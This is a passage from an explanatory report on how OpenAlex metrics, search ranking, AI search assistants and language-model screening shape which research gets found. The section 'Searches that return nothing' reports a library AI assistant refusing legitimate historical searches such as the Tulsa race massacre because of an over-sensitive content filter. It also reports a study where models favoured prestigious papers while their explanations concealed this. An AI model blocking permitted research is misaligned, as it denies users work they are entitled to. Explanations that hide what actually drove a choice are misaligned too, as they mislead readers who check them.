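There are also doubts about OpenAlex's arithmetic. De Zwaan (2025), in *Issues with OA FWCI and citation percentiles*, tried to reproduce the scores of all 2018 journal articles in one subfield. Only 230 of his results came within 10% of the official value. One paper with 14 citations had an official FWCI of 3.4, but he calculated 1.4, so the official calculation divided by an average of about 4 and his by about 10. Mok read the public code and suggested that part of the difference came from how it separates journal articles from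 conference papers. In early 2026 OpenAlex replaced the calculation with one that makes every comparison group average exactly 1.0, according to its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026). This may have fixed the problem, but a group can average 1.0 even if some of its papers belong in another group.

### Rankings and reports after the changes of 2026

OpenAlex changed three of the ingredients of FWCI within five months.

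| Date | What OpenAlex changed | Effect on FWCI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | The type of 49.6 million works, such as article or conference paper | Moved works between comparison groups |
| October 2026 | The topics of works | Changed the scores of most works |
| November 2026 | Citation counts, by adding 444 million citations | Raised counts and averages by different amounts |

In July, OpenAlex introduced about 160 rules for deciding a work's type. Mantena, an engineer there, writes that the number of conference papers rose from 2.8 million to 18.2 million, mostly because OpenAlex had previously labelled many of them as articles. A panel of three language models judged 78.1% of the new types correct, up from 69.3%.

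The November change came from software that matches a reference to the work it cites even if the reference has no DOI, the standard identifier for publications. Meyer (2026), in *444 million new citations*, reports that total citations rose by about 15%, with larger gains for books, theses and the humanities. Scores would have stayed the same if every comparable paper had gained 15%, but if a paper stayed at 12 citations while its group's average rose from 6 to 7.2, its score would have dropped from 2.0 to 1.7. Meyer tells users not to compare citation counts from before and after the change.

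All three changes probably made the data better, but they make trends hard to interpret. Consider a department with 100 papers, each with 12 citations, in a subfield that averages 6. If the new classifier moves half of them to a subfield that averages 15, the department's mean FWCI falls from 2.0 to 1.4. A dean comparing this year's report with last year's could conclude that research quality had dropped.

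Rankings have the same problem, to an extent that depends on their methods. According to Tay, the *Financial Times* uses OpenAlex's FWCI in its Research Insights ranking, which covers a selected set of journals, so new topics and citation counts can change a school's score. The Open Edition of the Leiden Ranking of universities also uses OpenAlex data, but van Eck and Waltman describe their own citation-based groups as a crucial building block for it. The October classifier therefore won't necessarily affect that ranking, though the new citations could.

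Users can trace the October change because OpenAlex saved every work's old topics as they stood on 5 October and published before-and-after profiles for countries and for the 109 institutions that support it. OpenAlex tells users who update their own copy of the catalogue to reload everything, because it did not change the date that marks when a record was last updated. Anyone who downloads only recently updated records could end up with a mixture of old and new topics.

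It also advises people who count papers by topic to leave out datasets and catalogue records. A few topics consist largely of records of individual runs of fusion devices, which an analyst could mistake for a surge in research.

### New subjects and an old list

The October change replaced the classifier but kept the same list of topics. A subject has no topic of its own if it emerged after 2023 or had fewer than 1,000 papers when van Eck and Waltman grouped the literature. The classifier puts papers on such a subject in the nearest existing topic, scatters them over several, or leaves them unclassified. People who follow a young subject, such as AI alignment, therefore can't rely on a topic filter to collect its papers.

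New subjects can also distort citation scores that divide a paper's citations by the average for its subfield. Suppose a subfield has 1,000 papers that average 6 citations each, and the classifier adds 100 papers on a fashionable new subject that average 30. The subfield's average rises to 8.2, so the score of an older kind of paper with 12 citations falls from 2.0 to 1.5. The papers on the new subject average 3.7, but they would average 1.0 by definition if they had their own comparison group. Evaluators would see them as exceptional when part of the difference came from the lack of a suitable category.

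OpenAlex's keywords are more flexible: there are 1.88 million of them, and Jason says that OpenAlex will add more as new fields appear. They also help readers find papers that describe a subject in different words. A search for the phrase "antimicrobial resistance" in titles and abstracts finds 118,099 works, and the matching keyword finds 122,550 more, of which an AI judge rated 81% as relevant. Keywords solve much of the problem for readers, but they don't help with citation scores, because FWCI compares papers by subfield.

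OpenAlex could produce a new list of topics by grouping the literature by citations again, but this would also move the boundaries of existing topics and break comparisons over time. Looking for clusters of recent papers that the classifier assigns with low confidence would be less disruptive and might show where topics are missing.

### Sorting research by development goal

OpenAlex also labels works by the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, using a separate model. The goals are political aims, such as ending hunger, so it is often unclear which research counts towards them. A paper on wheat genetics could be included under ending hunger because wheat is food, or left out because it isn't about hungry people.

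Armitage, Lorenz and Mikki (2020), in *Mapping scholarly publications related to the Sustainable Development Goals*, tested how much such decisions matter by comparing searches they had developed at the University of Bergen with Elsevier's searches for the same goals. One Bergen version accepted papers on a goal's general subject, while a stricter version also required a mention of action towards the goal. The Bergen and Elsevier searches found largely different papers, and the choice of search affected how countries ranked. Armitage and her colleagues advised caution with existing rankings based on the goals.

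The ranking of two countries can reverse depending on how broadly a research area is defined. Suppose one country publishes 1,000 papers on fish biology and 100 on sustainable fishing, while another publishes 100 and 400. If research on the goal for life below water includes both subjects, the first country leads by 1,100 papers to 500. If it includes only sustainable fishing, the second leads by 400 to 100.

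Ottaviani and Stahlschmidt (2024), in *On the performativity of SDG classifications in large bibliometric databases*, argue that databases partly create what they appear to measure, because their labels affect which research people see and how much impact it seems to have. To compare the classifications in Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex, they trained language models on the papers each database had assigned to five UN Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs) and examined the text the models produced. The results depended heavily on the choice of model, the training process and how the models generated text, as well as on the papers, so the experiment is weak evidence of a particular bias in any one database.

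It also did not measure what people do with the labels, which the argument about performativity depends on. The effect would be easy to see if a funder invited universities to apply based on how many papers they had published on a goal. In the fishing example, a broad definition of the goal would favour universities in the first country, and a strict one those in the second.

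## Ranking and recommending papers to readers

Subject labels affect which searches can find a paper, but its position in the results also affects whether anyone reads it. *Google Scholar's Ranking Algorithm*, by Beel and Gipp, cites a study of web search in which about 42% of clicks went to the first result and about 90% to the first page. If researchers search similarly, a small change in the ranking rules can redirect a lot of attention.

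### How a search engine orders papers

Ranking usually starts with word matching. A common formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight than common ones, as the arXiv biology classifier did. Each repetition of a word adds less to a paper's score than the one before. The number of people who have read or cited the paper does not affect the score.

A broad search can match thousands of papers about equally well, so many engines also use citation counts and recency. A simple version is

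score = text match + a × log(1 + citations) − b × log(1 + age in years)

where the operator chooses the weights a and b. Popularity enters through the citation term. The logarithm limits its effect, so a paper with 1,000 citations gets about three times the bonus of a paper with ten. The age term helps new papers, which have had little time to collect citations. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026), in *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, quote the developers of Semantic Scholar, a free search engine from the Allen Institute for AI, as saying that its data service emphasises title matches and recent, highly cited papers.

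An operator can also train a model on past clicks. Besides relevance, clicks reflect where papers appeared in earlier rankings and probably how well known their authors are, so popularity can affect the ranking even if the model has no citation counts. Engineers can correct for position, but not for authors' fame, by giving more weight to clicks on lower-ranked papers. If readers look at the tenth result a quarter as often as the first, a click on the tenth counts four times as much.

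Other models learn from citations by predicting which papers a researcher would cite, but citations are also biased. Nishioka, Färber and Saier (2022), in *How Does Author Affiliation Affect Preprint Citation Count?*, compared citations to 36,628 biology preprints with citations to the journal versions of the same papers. Citation inequality between institutions was about twice as high for the preprints, with a Gini coefficient of 0.23 against 0.12, where 0 means perfect equality. Both versions had the same authors, so readers may rely more on an institution's name when a paper has not passed peer review.

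### Google Scholar in 2008

Google has published only a vague description of how Google Scholar ranks papers. To learn more, Beel and Gipp ran 1,050 searches of full texts and 1,050 of titles in November 2008 and recorded the citation counts of almost 1.4 million results. In the full-text searches, highly cited papers were far more common at the top:

| | No citations | More than 1,000 citations |
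|---|---|---|
| All results | 23.3% | 0.8% |
| Top ten | 14.7% | 9.4% |
| First result | 10.8% | 16.7% |

They concluded that citation counts had more weight than any other factor. The table shows a strong association, but it can't establish how much weight citations had, because highly cited papers may also do well on other factors, such as the journal's name. The association may have been stronger than it looks. Google displayed at most 1,000 results per search, and most searches matched more than 10,000 papers, so the first row leaves out all papers ranked below the top 1,000.

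The pattern was clear only on average. Beel and Gipp could not explain why some searches, including one for "science", showed no relation between citations and rank. Many of their search terms were random combinations such as "finish father". When they tried realistic phrases such as "impact factor", the pattern appeared more often.

Google has had 18 years to change its algorithm, so these figures may no longer hold. The criticism has continued, though. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) argues that search engines may favour highly cited papers because such "safe" results draw fewer complaints, and proposes a setting that lets readers choose how much popularity counts.

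Whether popularity improves a ranking seems to depend on what else the ranking uses. Färber and colleagues cite a 2007 system that weighted papers by the popularity of their journals or conferences and outperformed its rivals by at least 8.5%. *Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) used embeddings to predict which papers review articles would cite, and found that adding citation counts or recency at any weight generally made the predictions worse. Popularity may help most when text matching is crude. The 2026 paper also suggests that review authors may choose references more carefully than most authors do, which could explain the difference.

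### Recommending papers without a search

A recommender suggests papers based on what a reader has already read or saved. One approach compares texts. SPECTER, a model that the Allen Institute released in 2020 and uses in Semantic Scholar, turns a paper's title and abstract into an embedding. It learned from sets of three papers: a starting paper, a paper it cites and a paper it does not cite. Training penalises the model unless the cited paper is closer to the starting paper by a set margin:

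loss = max(0, distance to cited paper − distance to uncited paper + margin)

If the cited paper is at a distance of 3 and the uncited paper is at 3.5, with a margin of 1, the loss is 0.5, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. To make the task harder, some of the uncited papers come from the cited paper's own reference list, so they are usually on a related subject.

Semantic Scholar can then recommend papers whose embeddings are close to those of papers the reader saved. This comparison doesn't use citation counts, so a paper published yesterday can rank first. Popularity does affect training, because a much-cited paper is used more often as an example of a cited paper.

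The other approach, collaborative filtering, compares readers and ignores the text. If 30 people saved the same two papers as a new user, and 20 of them also saved a third, the system recommends the third. This directly favours popular papers, because a paper with 1,000 readers is more likely to be in these people's libraries than a paper with ten, and a paper with no readers cannot be in any of them. The problem is bigger for papers than for films. Färber and colleagues cite a comparison in which the data on users' choices were about a thousand times sparser at Mendeley, a service for organising references, than at Netflix.

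### Evidence from papers and evidence from films

Much of what people say about bias in scholarly recommenders comes from research on other products. The review by Färber and colleagues includes both kinds of evidence:

| Finding | Data |
|---|---|
| 99% of items had fewer than 50 recorded interactions with users | CiteULike, a site for saving papers |
| Four recommendation methods suggested popular papers more often | CiteULike |
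| Almost 95% of recommended papers came from the same field, compared with 82% after a correction for exposure | Two citation networks |
| Users never saw more than 80% of the items | Films and music |
| As a network grew, a handful of users gained influence over everyone's recommendations | Ratings of faces and jokes |

Färber and colleagues found no figures from scholarly data on how often researchers follow their peers' choices against their own judgement. They infer from studies of Google's general results that people also favour the top results in Google Scholar and PubMed. This is plausible, although someone preparing a systematic review will look much further down the list than a typical Google user.

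The CiteULike result is also weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Under the measure used, a recommender is unbiased only if it suggests papers about equally often regardless of popularity. But a paper that interests more people should reach more people. Popularity bias means favouring popular papers more than their relevance warrants. A better test, which Färber and colleagues also describe, is to take two papers that a reader likes and check whether the recommender ranks the more popular one higher.

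### Measuring exposure

Exposure is how often, and how prominently, a system puts a paper before readers. A common way to estimate it from a paper's rank is

exposure = 1 / log₂(1 + rank)

The first result has an exposure of 1, the second 0.63, the tenth 0.29 and the hundredth 0.15. If two papers are equally relevant but one always ranks first and the other tenth, the higher-ranked paper gets more than three times as much exposure as the other. If they alternated between those positions, each would average 0.64.

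The formula probably understates the advantage of coming first. It gives the top result 22% of the exposure on a page of ten, but in the web study that Beel and Gipp cite, the top result received almost half of the first page's clicks. Some of those clicks must have come because the top results were better, so clicks don't measure exposure alone. Neither figure shows whether exposure leads to more citations.

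### An experiment in sharing exposure

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs to compare search systems, tested ways of spreading exposure more evenly in its 2019 and 2020 Fair Ranking Track. The track used real Semantic Scholar searches, the papers that had appeared in the results, and readers' clicks. The main task was to reorder those papers. Each search was repeated many times (100 times in 2020), so a program could vary which papers came first.

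The organisers then checked whether authors in richer and poorer countries received the exposure that their papers' relevance justified. They kept the groups secret until the teams had submitted their rankings. In their model of attention, exposure fell much faster down the ranking than in the logarithmic formula. They assumed that a reader goes on to the next result at most half the time, which gives the tenth paper an exposure of 0.002 or less.

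Sharing exposure among papers doesn't have to make results less relevant. The 2019 organisers assumed that a relevant paper satisfies a reader 70% of the time. Readers lose nothing if two relevant papers take turns in first place, because the chance of satisfying a reader is 80.5% in either order. But if a relevant paper takes turns with an irrelevant one, the average chance falls from 70% to 52.5%.

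In *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track*, Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2020) report that random shuffling shared exposure well but gave readers the worst results of any method. The best programs in 2020 also varied the order, but they took relevance into account. In *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track*, Biega, Diaz and colleagues (2021) report that these programs scored about 0.43, compared with 1.07 for the worst, on a scale where 0 means that exposure matched the target exactly. The best programs also kept relevance relatively high, so exposure can be shared with only a modest loss of relevance.

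Adjusting for author groups did not always help. *University of Washington at TREC 2020 Fairness Ranking Track* (2020) describes a method that infers authors' demographic characteristics and lets the operator decide how much they count. The team's plain word-matching entry scored better than all its adjusted entries, both when reordering a given list and when searching the whole collection. A ranking that is fair to one set of groups may also be unfair to another. In 2019, the programs that were fairest across rich and poor countries were not the fairest when the organisers grouped authors by h-index, a measure of how many highly cited papers someone has.

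The click data limit what the track can show. In 2019 the organisers counted a paper as relevant if anyone had clicked on it. They acknowledged that readers may favour prestigious authors when they click, which is the habit they wanted to counteract. The programs worked with only the top six results that year, so they could not move up a good paper that Semantic Scholar had ranked fiftieth. The 2020 track used the first 30 results and corrected the clicks for each paper's position in the list. In 2021 the track moved to Wikimedia articles, according to *Fairness in Ranking* (2021).

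### How AI search assistants work

Vendors use the term "AI-powered search" for several things. In *What a year of testing & thinking about AI academic search taught me*, Tay distinguishes summaries added to ordinary results, matching by embeddings, language models that help retrieve or rank papers, and tools that write an answer from many papers. One product may combine several of these.

Primo Research Assistant, a tool for library catalogues, uses a language model to turn a question into several keyword searches joined by OR, according to Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant*. The system runs the searches on a central index, uses embeddings to reorder up to 30 of the top results, and gives the abstracts of the best five to the model, which writes a summary with references. The sixth paper would have an exposure of 0.36 in an ordinary list but has none in the summary,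 although a reader can open a longer list.

The tool also excludes all Elsevier and JSTOR collections, so a relevant Elsevier paper cannot appear among the five sources. By October 2025, Primo's assistant and its counterpart for Summon, another library catalogue, were available at more than 600 institutions and handled over 90,000 searches a week, according to IGeLU's *Empower your Research and Discovery with Primo and Summon Research Assistants* (2025).

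The Allen Institute's Asta searches more widely, by keyword across about 108 million abstracts and by meaning across passages from more than 12 million open-access papers. It selects the 50 most relevant results from up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts, extracts quotations, groups the quotations by theme and writes a report. *Eliot* (2026) describes other designs. Google's Scholar Labs breaks a question into parts and searches Google Scholar for each, so it probably favors some of the same kinds of papers as Google Scholar. Undermind also follows citations from one paper to another, which makes papers with many citations easier to find.

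### Papers that assistants favour or miss

Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta the same ten questions about research evaluation on two days in late 2025. For one question, 34% of the references in the first report reappeared in the second, while for another 95% did. A single report is therefore a poor guide to which papers Asta favours. About 21% of the references in the first round had more than 100 citations, and 11% had none, but without a list of all the relevant papers, we cannot tell whether Asta prefers highly cited work. Across all users' questions, it cited more papers from arXiv than from any other source, followed by the open-access journal *PLoS One*, as one would expect from a tool that can search the full text only of open-access papers.

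*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested five AI tools against a known list of 102 articles. Each tool found fewer than half of them. Together they found 57, including all six from the *International Journal of Climatology* but none of the three from the *Journal of Geophysical Research: Atmospheres*. The tools were worse at finding older papers. Without library access, OpenAI's Codex found 28% of articles from before 2000 and 59% of those from 2020 onward, and Anthropic's Claude Code found 6% and 33%. Barriers to access probably explain some of this. Google Scholar, for example, interrupted Codex with a test meant to keep out automated programs.

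*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models prefer prestigious papers. For each of 250 computer science questions, eight models chose the best of ten papers based on their titles, abstracts and details such as authors, journal or conference, and citations. When the researchers swapped these details between high- and low-prestige papers but left the titles and abstracts alone, 39% of the choices changed.

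That figure overstates the effect of prestige. The models ran on their default settings, so some answers might have changed if the team had asked the same question again, and only 41% of the changes favoured the paper that now looked more prestigious. The overall shares are more convincing, because random variation alone would not produce the drop they show. Top-tier papers made up 30% of the candidates, and their share of the recommendations fell from 52% with their real details to 32.5% with a lesser paper's details.

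In a pilot with three small models, the journal or conference influenced the models' choices most and the authors' institution hardly at all. GPT-5.4 changed 22% of its choices and a small Llama model changed 63%, so newer models may do better still. Telling models to judge only the abstract reduced the changes from 44% to 31%. But mentions of prestige in the models' explanations fell much further, from 32% to 8%, so a reader who checks the explanations could easily miss the bias. The team supplied the papers, and a live tool might behave differently because it has to find them first.

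### Can semantic search help little-cited work?

Semantic search, which uses embeddings to compare meanings and needs no citations, could offset some of this bias. It could match a search for "phone software for partially sighted readers" to the Peruvian trial even if the abstract says "reading app" and "low vision". The 2026 experiment with review articles supports this approach, since similarity alone generally predicted references better than similarity combined with citation counts.

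Shelley wrote on a personal blog in 2026 that, in her experience, AI search rarely finds anything that a good keyword search cannot, though she works mostly in fields with well-indexed databases and expects larger gains elsewhere. Keyword search can also return many more results when it covers full texts. For "Spanish plume", a weather pattern, Google Scholar returned 183 results, while Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11.

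The uncited papers among Asta's references show that semantic tools can surface obscure work, but keyword search might have found those papers too. Asta uses both methods, and 14.7% of the top ten results in Beel and Gipp's full-text searches also had no citations. A fair test would run both kinds of search on the same collection, have specialists judge the results, and count the relevant little-cited papers that only one method found. Until someone does this, the case for semantic search rests mainly on how it works.

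### Searches that return nothing

An assistant can also block searches on a whole subject. Within a week of the launch of Summon's research assistant in March 2025, librarians noticed that it returned errors for "Tulsa race riot" and "Tulsa race massacre". In *We Couldn’t Generate an Answer for your Question*, Singley reports getting the same error for "Rwandan genocide", "lynchings in the united states" and "COVID-19". Ex Libris blamed its AI provider's safety policies and suggested searching for "tulsa black wall street" instead. Singley expected that students who saw the error would change their topic without telling anyone.

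The cause, according to McKissock's *When AI Shadowbans Research* (2025), was a content filter in Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. Such filters check both the question and the model's answer for violence, hate and other harmful material, and they can wrongly flag history as incitement. Clarivate, which owns Ex Libris, acknowledges in *Guardrails for Responsible AI* that the settings were sometimes over-sensitive. After it adjusted them, searches about genocide and civil rights history worked again, while requests for instructions on building weapons remained blocked.

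Some searches may have failed only because they were too short. When Winona State University repeated the searches in September 2025, "COVID-19" and "Gaza War" still failed, but "How many people have died of COVID 19?" and "War in Gaza" worked. The instructions for Primo's assistant require at least two words and ten characters, and anything shorter produces the same error message as the blocked searches did. "Gaza War" has eight characters and "War in Gaza" has eleven. If Summon's assistant had the same rule in early 2025, the rule would also explain the errors for "lynching" and "january 6" in Singley's list, but not those for the Tulsa massacre or the Rwandan genocide. With separate messages for short and blocked questions, students would know whether to add a word or ask a librarian.

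## Selecting studies for evidence reviews

People who prepare systematic reviews try to find every relevant study, however low a search engine ranks it. They often combine the studies' results into a pooled estimate. People who write medical guidelines may rely on that estimate without reading the studies, so a study that the reviewers miss is often absent from the guideline too.

Reviewers usually weight each study by one divided by the square of its standard error, which measures how uncertain its result is:

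pooled estimate = Σ(weight × result) / Σ weight

Suppose two trials of reading apps each found a gain of 10 words per minute, while the imaginary trial from Peru found a gain of 1. If all three are equally precise, the pooled gain is 7 words per minute, and it rises to 10 if the reviewers miss the Peruvian trial. If that trial had twice the standard error of the others, it would have a quarter of the weight of each, and missing it would raise the estimate from 9 to 10.

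Reviewers turn to software because finding every relevant study takes a long time. Zabaleta and Lin (2026) report in *SciLitBench* that one high-quality review can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

### The screening cycle

Reviewers first search several databases and remove duplicate records. An indexing error in a database may hide a relevant paper from this search. The reviewers then read a first batch of titles and abstracts, called the seed, and label each record as relevant or irrelevant. A classifier learns from these labels and ranks the unread records. The reviewers read the records at the top, and the program retrains on their decisions and ranks the rest again. This continues until the reviewers decide to stop. They then read the full text of every paper they kept.

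This cycle is called active learning, and ASReview is one of the best-known programs that use it. Its default model originally combined word counts with naive Bayes, like arXiv's subject classifier. Version 2, released in 2025, switched to a support vector machine. Reviewers judge every record they see, so the software causes them to miss a relevant paper only if they stop before it comes up.

The benefit varies a lot between reviews. *When to stop reviewing* (Kempny, Annac and colleagues, 2026) used 35,000 simulations to repeat the screening for five completed reviews. To find every relevant study, reviewers would have had to read an average of 2.9% of the records for one review and 76.9% for another.

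### Cochrane's trial classifier

Cochrane's classifier does not need new labels for each review. About 90% of Cochrane reviews accept only randomised trials, so a program that recognises trials can remove irrelevant records for those reviews. Thomas and colleagues trained it on 280,620 records that volunteers had labelled, including 20,454 trials. It combines two support vector machines. One uses single words and phrases of two or three words, such as "randomized controlled trial". The other uses only single words, but its training data repeat the trial records to make up for their rarity.

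The team set the threshold using records collected in 2000 and 2001, which were harder to classify than recent ones because authors then described trial designs less consistently. In 2018 the classifier spared Cochrane's volunteers from checking 185,039 of 449,480 records.

In the team's test on studies from earlier reviews, the classifier lost 224 studies (0.5%), which affected 178 of 4,296 reviews. A study counted as lost only if the classifier rejected every report of it, since reviewers would find the study from a single remaining report. The test could not include trials that the earlier reviewers had missed. The older method, Cochrane's standard keyword filter for trials, also misses some, with a recall of 98.5%.

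### Language models as screeners

A language model can apply a review's written criteria without any labelled examples to start from. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2024), in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles*, tested six models on 23 Cochrane reviews. The models kept more records when the prompt favoured inclusion more strongly, so its wording worked much like a threshold. The best precision was 0.93 on a sample of 800 records, many of them relevant. On the full search results of almost 120,000 records, precision was below 0.10, as expected when so few of the records are relevant. Recall ranged from 0.76 to 1.00.

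In later tests, recall also differed widely between reviews. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that a system called otto-SR had a recall of 96.7% on 32,357 records from five reviews, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), several models found most of the relevant studies in a review with 821 abstracts, but most models missed many in a review with 7,741. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* reports an average recall of 83.6% for 515 prompts on four reviews, with a standard deviation of 17 points. A tool's average recall is therefore a poor predictor of its recall on a new question.

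The same model can give different answers on the same review. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) had people and models screen 1,131 records for a review of what gaze means in social interaction. The review team later judged 316 of the papers eligible.

| Who screened | Eligible papers kept | All records kept |
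|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, first run | 261 (83%) | 493 (44%) |
| GPT-5.4, second run | 262 (83%) | 509 (45%) |
| Both GPT-5.4 runs | 276 (87%) | 548 (48%) |
| One reviewer and the first GPT-5.4 run | 307 (97%) | 648 (57%) |
| One reviewer and a team of assistants | 310 (98%) | 647 (57%) |

The last three rows count a record as kept if either screener kept it. The reviewer, the assistants and GPT-5.4 each found about 83% of the eligible papers on their own. But running a model twice is a weak substitute for a second opinion, because both GPT-5.4 runs missed the same 40 eligible papers, while only six were missed by both the reviewer and the assistants. If two screeners with these recalls made independent errors, they would both miss about nine or ten of the same papers.

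The comparison somewhat favours people. The team read a paper's full text only if at least one of the four original screenings had kept its record, and the reviewer and the assistants did two of those screenings. An eligible paper that both missed was therefore less likely to be counted.

How the team submitted the records may also have affected the results. GPT-5.4 found only about two-thirds of the eligible papers when it received all the records at once instead of in separate files, but the team did not isolate the effect of file size.

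Zabaleta and Lin measured how much precision falls as the required recall rises. They tested 22 models with downloadable weights on a review of methods for automating reviews, and let groups of models vote on each record. The best combination had a precision of 0.28 when it had to find every relevant abstract, 0.41 at a recall of at least 98%, and 0.45 at 95%. The test set was small because the 2,000 records they first labelled contained only 52 relevant ones.

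Models can also screen full papers. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, Llama 3.1 had a recall of 93% to 100% at this stage across five reviews. Zabaleta and Lin saved little work here, because their most cautious setup discarded only 27 of 812 papers and reviewers still had to reject another 57.

### When to stop reading

Suppose a search returns 5,000 records. The reviewers read the 1,500 that the program ranks highest and find 95 relevant studies. They then read a random sample of 300 of the 3,500 remaining records and find no relevant studies.

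Some relevant studies could still remain unread. If a share p of the unread records were relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of 300 would be about (1 − p)³⁰⁰. It falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the upper 95% confidence bound. If 1% of the 3,500 unread records were relevant, the reviewers would have missed 35 studies and found 95 of 130, a recall of only 73%.

The exact calculation gives 33 missed studies and a recall of 74%. It uses the hypergeometric distribution because reviewers do not put a record back after drawing it. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, turned this calculation into a stopping rule. Reviewers choose a target recall and a confidence level, and stop once the data rule out a recall below the target at that confidence level.

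Confirming a recall of 95% in this example would take a much larger sample. To rule out six or more missed studies, the reviewers would have to draw about 1,375 unread records and find no relevant ones. They would then have read 2,875 of the 5,000 records.

The usual measure of how much effort a program saves is work saved over sampling (WSS):

WSS = (unread records / all records) − (1 − recall)

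The formula subtracts 1 − recall because people who read in random order can also save work by accepting misses. To reach 95% recall, they would have to read about 95% of the records, which saves 5% of the work. With the sample of 300, the reviewers leave 3,200 of 5,000 records unread. Their WSS is 0.64 if they missed nothing but 0.38 if recall is 74%, so they can't calculate it without knowing how many studies they missed.

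Estimating the number of relevant studies in advance is not a reliable way to decide when to stop screening. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen give the example of 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, from which reviewers first read a random 1,000. If the reviewers aim to find 95% of the number this sample suggests, they will stop too early 48% of the time. Another 29% of the time, the estimate is so high that they never reach their target and read every record.

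Many reviewers instead stop after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. Kempny and colleagues describe a team that stopped after 100, having read 2,908 of 35,353 records, and later found more relevant studies through reference lists. Long runs of irrelevant records can occur in the middle of screening, perhaps because the program has used up one group of similar papers and has not yet reached the next.

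Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, `Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 stopping methods on 81 sets of screened records. Stopping after a fixed run of irrelevant records yielded an average of 34% of the relevant ones, across all the run lengths they tried. Only Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's method never stopped before it reached its target. However, when the target was 95% of the relevant records, reviewers read about a third of the remaining records after they had already reached it. Müller-Hansen is also an author of the comparison, but the team published its code so that others can check the result.

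A random check of discarded records is useful even when its result looks reassuring. Zabaleta and Lin's models discarded 36,816 abstracts, and a sample of 500 contained two relevant ones. Zabaleta and Lin describe this 0.4% rate as low, but across all the discarded abstracts it implies about 147 missed, compared with 1,819 found, which puts recall at about 93%. Since the estimate rests on two abstracts, the true recall could be from about 77% to 99%.

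Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, propose that reviewers stop screening when the studies found so far are enough to settle the review's conclusion. When tried on reviews of diagnostic tests, this method saved a lot of reading, and most conclusions were consistent with the full evidence. It may suit a reviewer who needs only the overall answer, but it does not aim to find every study.

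### Which studies screening misses

A program that learns from the relevant papers found so far will probably be slow to find a relevant paper that uses different words. In *Impact of Active learning model and prior knowledge on discovery time* (2024), Byrne, Hofstee and colleagues simulated a review of methods for predicting software faults. On average, the easiest relevant paper came up after 26 records and the hardest after 1,682. Changing how the program represented text affected the hard papers more than changing the classifier did, which fits the idea that their wording made them hard to find. But the team did not investigate the cause, and the original reviewers may have mislabelled some of these papers.

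A language model can match more synonyms, but it can also rank relevant studies very low. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, Sung, Altahsh and Garrison (2026) used GPT-5 to rank 144,120 abstracts from searches for 25 Cochrane reviews. It ranked 79% of the included studies' main reports in the top 15%, but the lowest-ranked main report came below 89% of the abstracts. The team could not explain the low rankings. They also tried ASReview on ten reviews, stopping after 500 records per review. By then they had found 89% of the included papers, and some of the rest might have come up soon afterwards.

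Researchers often remove records without abstracts and papers in languages other than English before testing, so there is less evidence about them. Sanghera and colleagues dropped 8,604 records that had no abstract, and Sung and colleagues used only abstracts in English. High recall in these tests may therefore not extend to the kinds of records they excluded. Reviewers could have people screen papers in languages their program hasn't been tested on, as Cochrane does with records that have little text.

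Checking reference lists can recover some of the studies that machine-assisted screening wrongly excludes. In *The semi-automation of title and abstract screening*, it found 10 of 17 such studies. But this works only for studies that other authors have cited, so it does little for papers that have received little attention.

### Do missed studies change conclusions?

The evidence on whether missing studies changes a review's conclusions is mixed and covers few reviews. Byrne and colleagues cite a case in which leaving out the papers that active learning found last did not change a meta-analysis's conclusions. Thomas and colleagues did not recalculate the results of the 178 reviews that would have lost a trial, so their study shows only that at least 96% of reviews would have been unaffected.

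The clearest examples of harm come from human screening. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* gathered tests in which one person screened alone. Researchers had recalculated the results for seven of these screenings, and in three, the missed studies would have substantially changed the meta-analyses' findings. One inexperienced reviewer missed 11 of 19 studies.

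Software can also find studies that human reviewers missed. When otto-SR repeated and updated 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviewers had found 64. After people checked its work, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. Studies published after the original reviews may account for some of these changes.

### Human error and the RAISE guidance

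Whether machine screening is good enough depends partly on how well people screen without it. According to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*, people who screened alone missed a median of 5% of studies (range 0% to 58%). *Decoding semi-automated title-abstract screening* used ten completed reviews to simulate screening done partly by people and partly by a program called Abstrackr. This combined approach would have missed 11 of the records that the reviews included, compared with 44 for a single reviewer.

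These are good arguments for adding software to a single reviewer, but weaker ones for replacing one of two reviewers with it. In the gaze review, the reviewer and GPT-5.4 together found three fewer eligible papers than the reviewer and the assistants did, and kept almost the same number of records. Using the model took perhaps 12 to 24 minutes of someone's attention, while the assistants worked for about 27 hours. Adding the model to a review that would otherwise have only one screener is a large gain for little extra work.

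Cochrane and three other organisations that produce or support reviews set out their expectations in *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (2025). They endorse the RAISE framework (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). Under the statement, reviewers remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and for meeting legal and ethical standards. Cochrane says reviewers must also report their use of AI openly and ensure it does not compromise the review's rigour or integrity.

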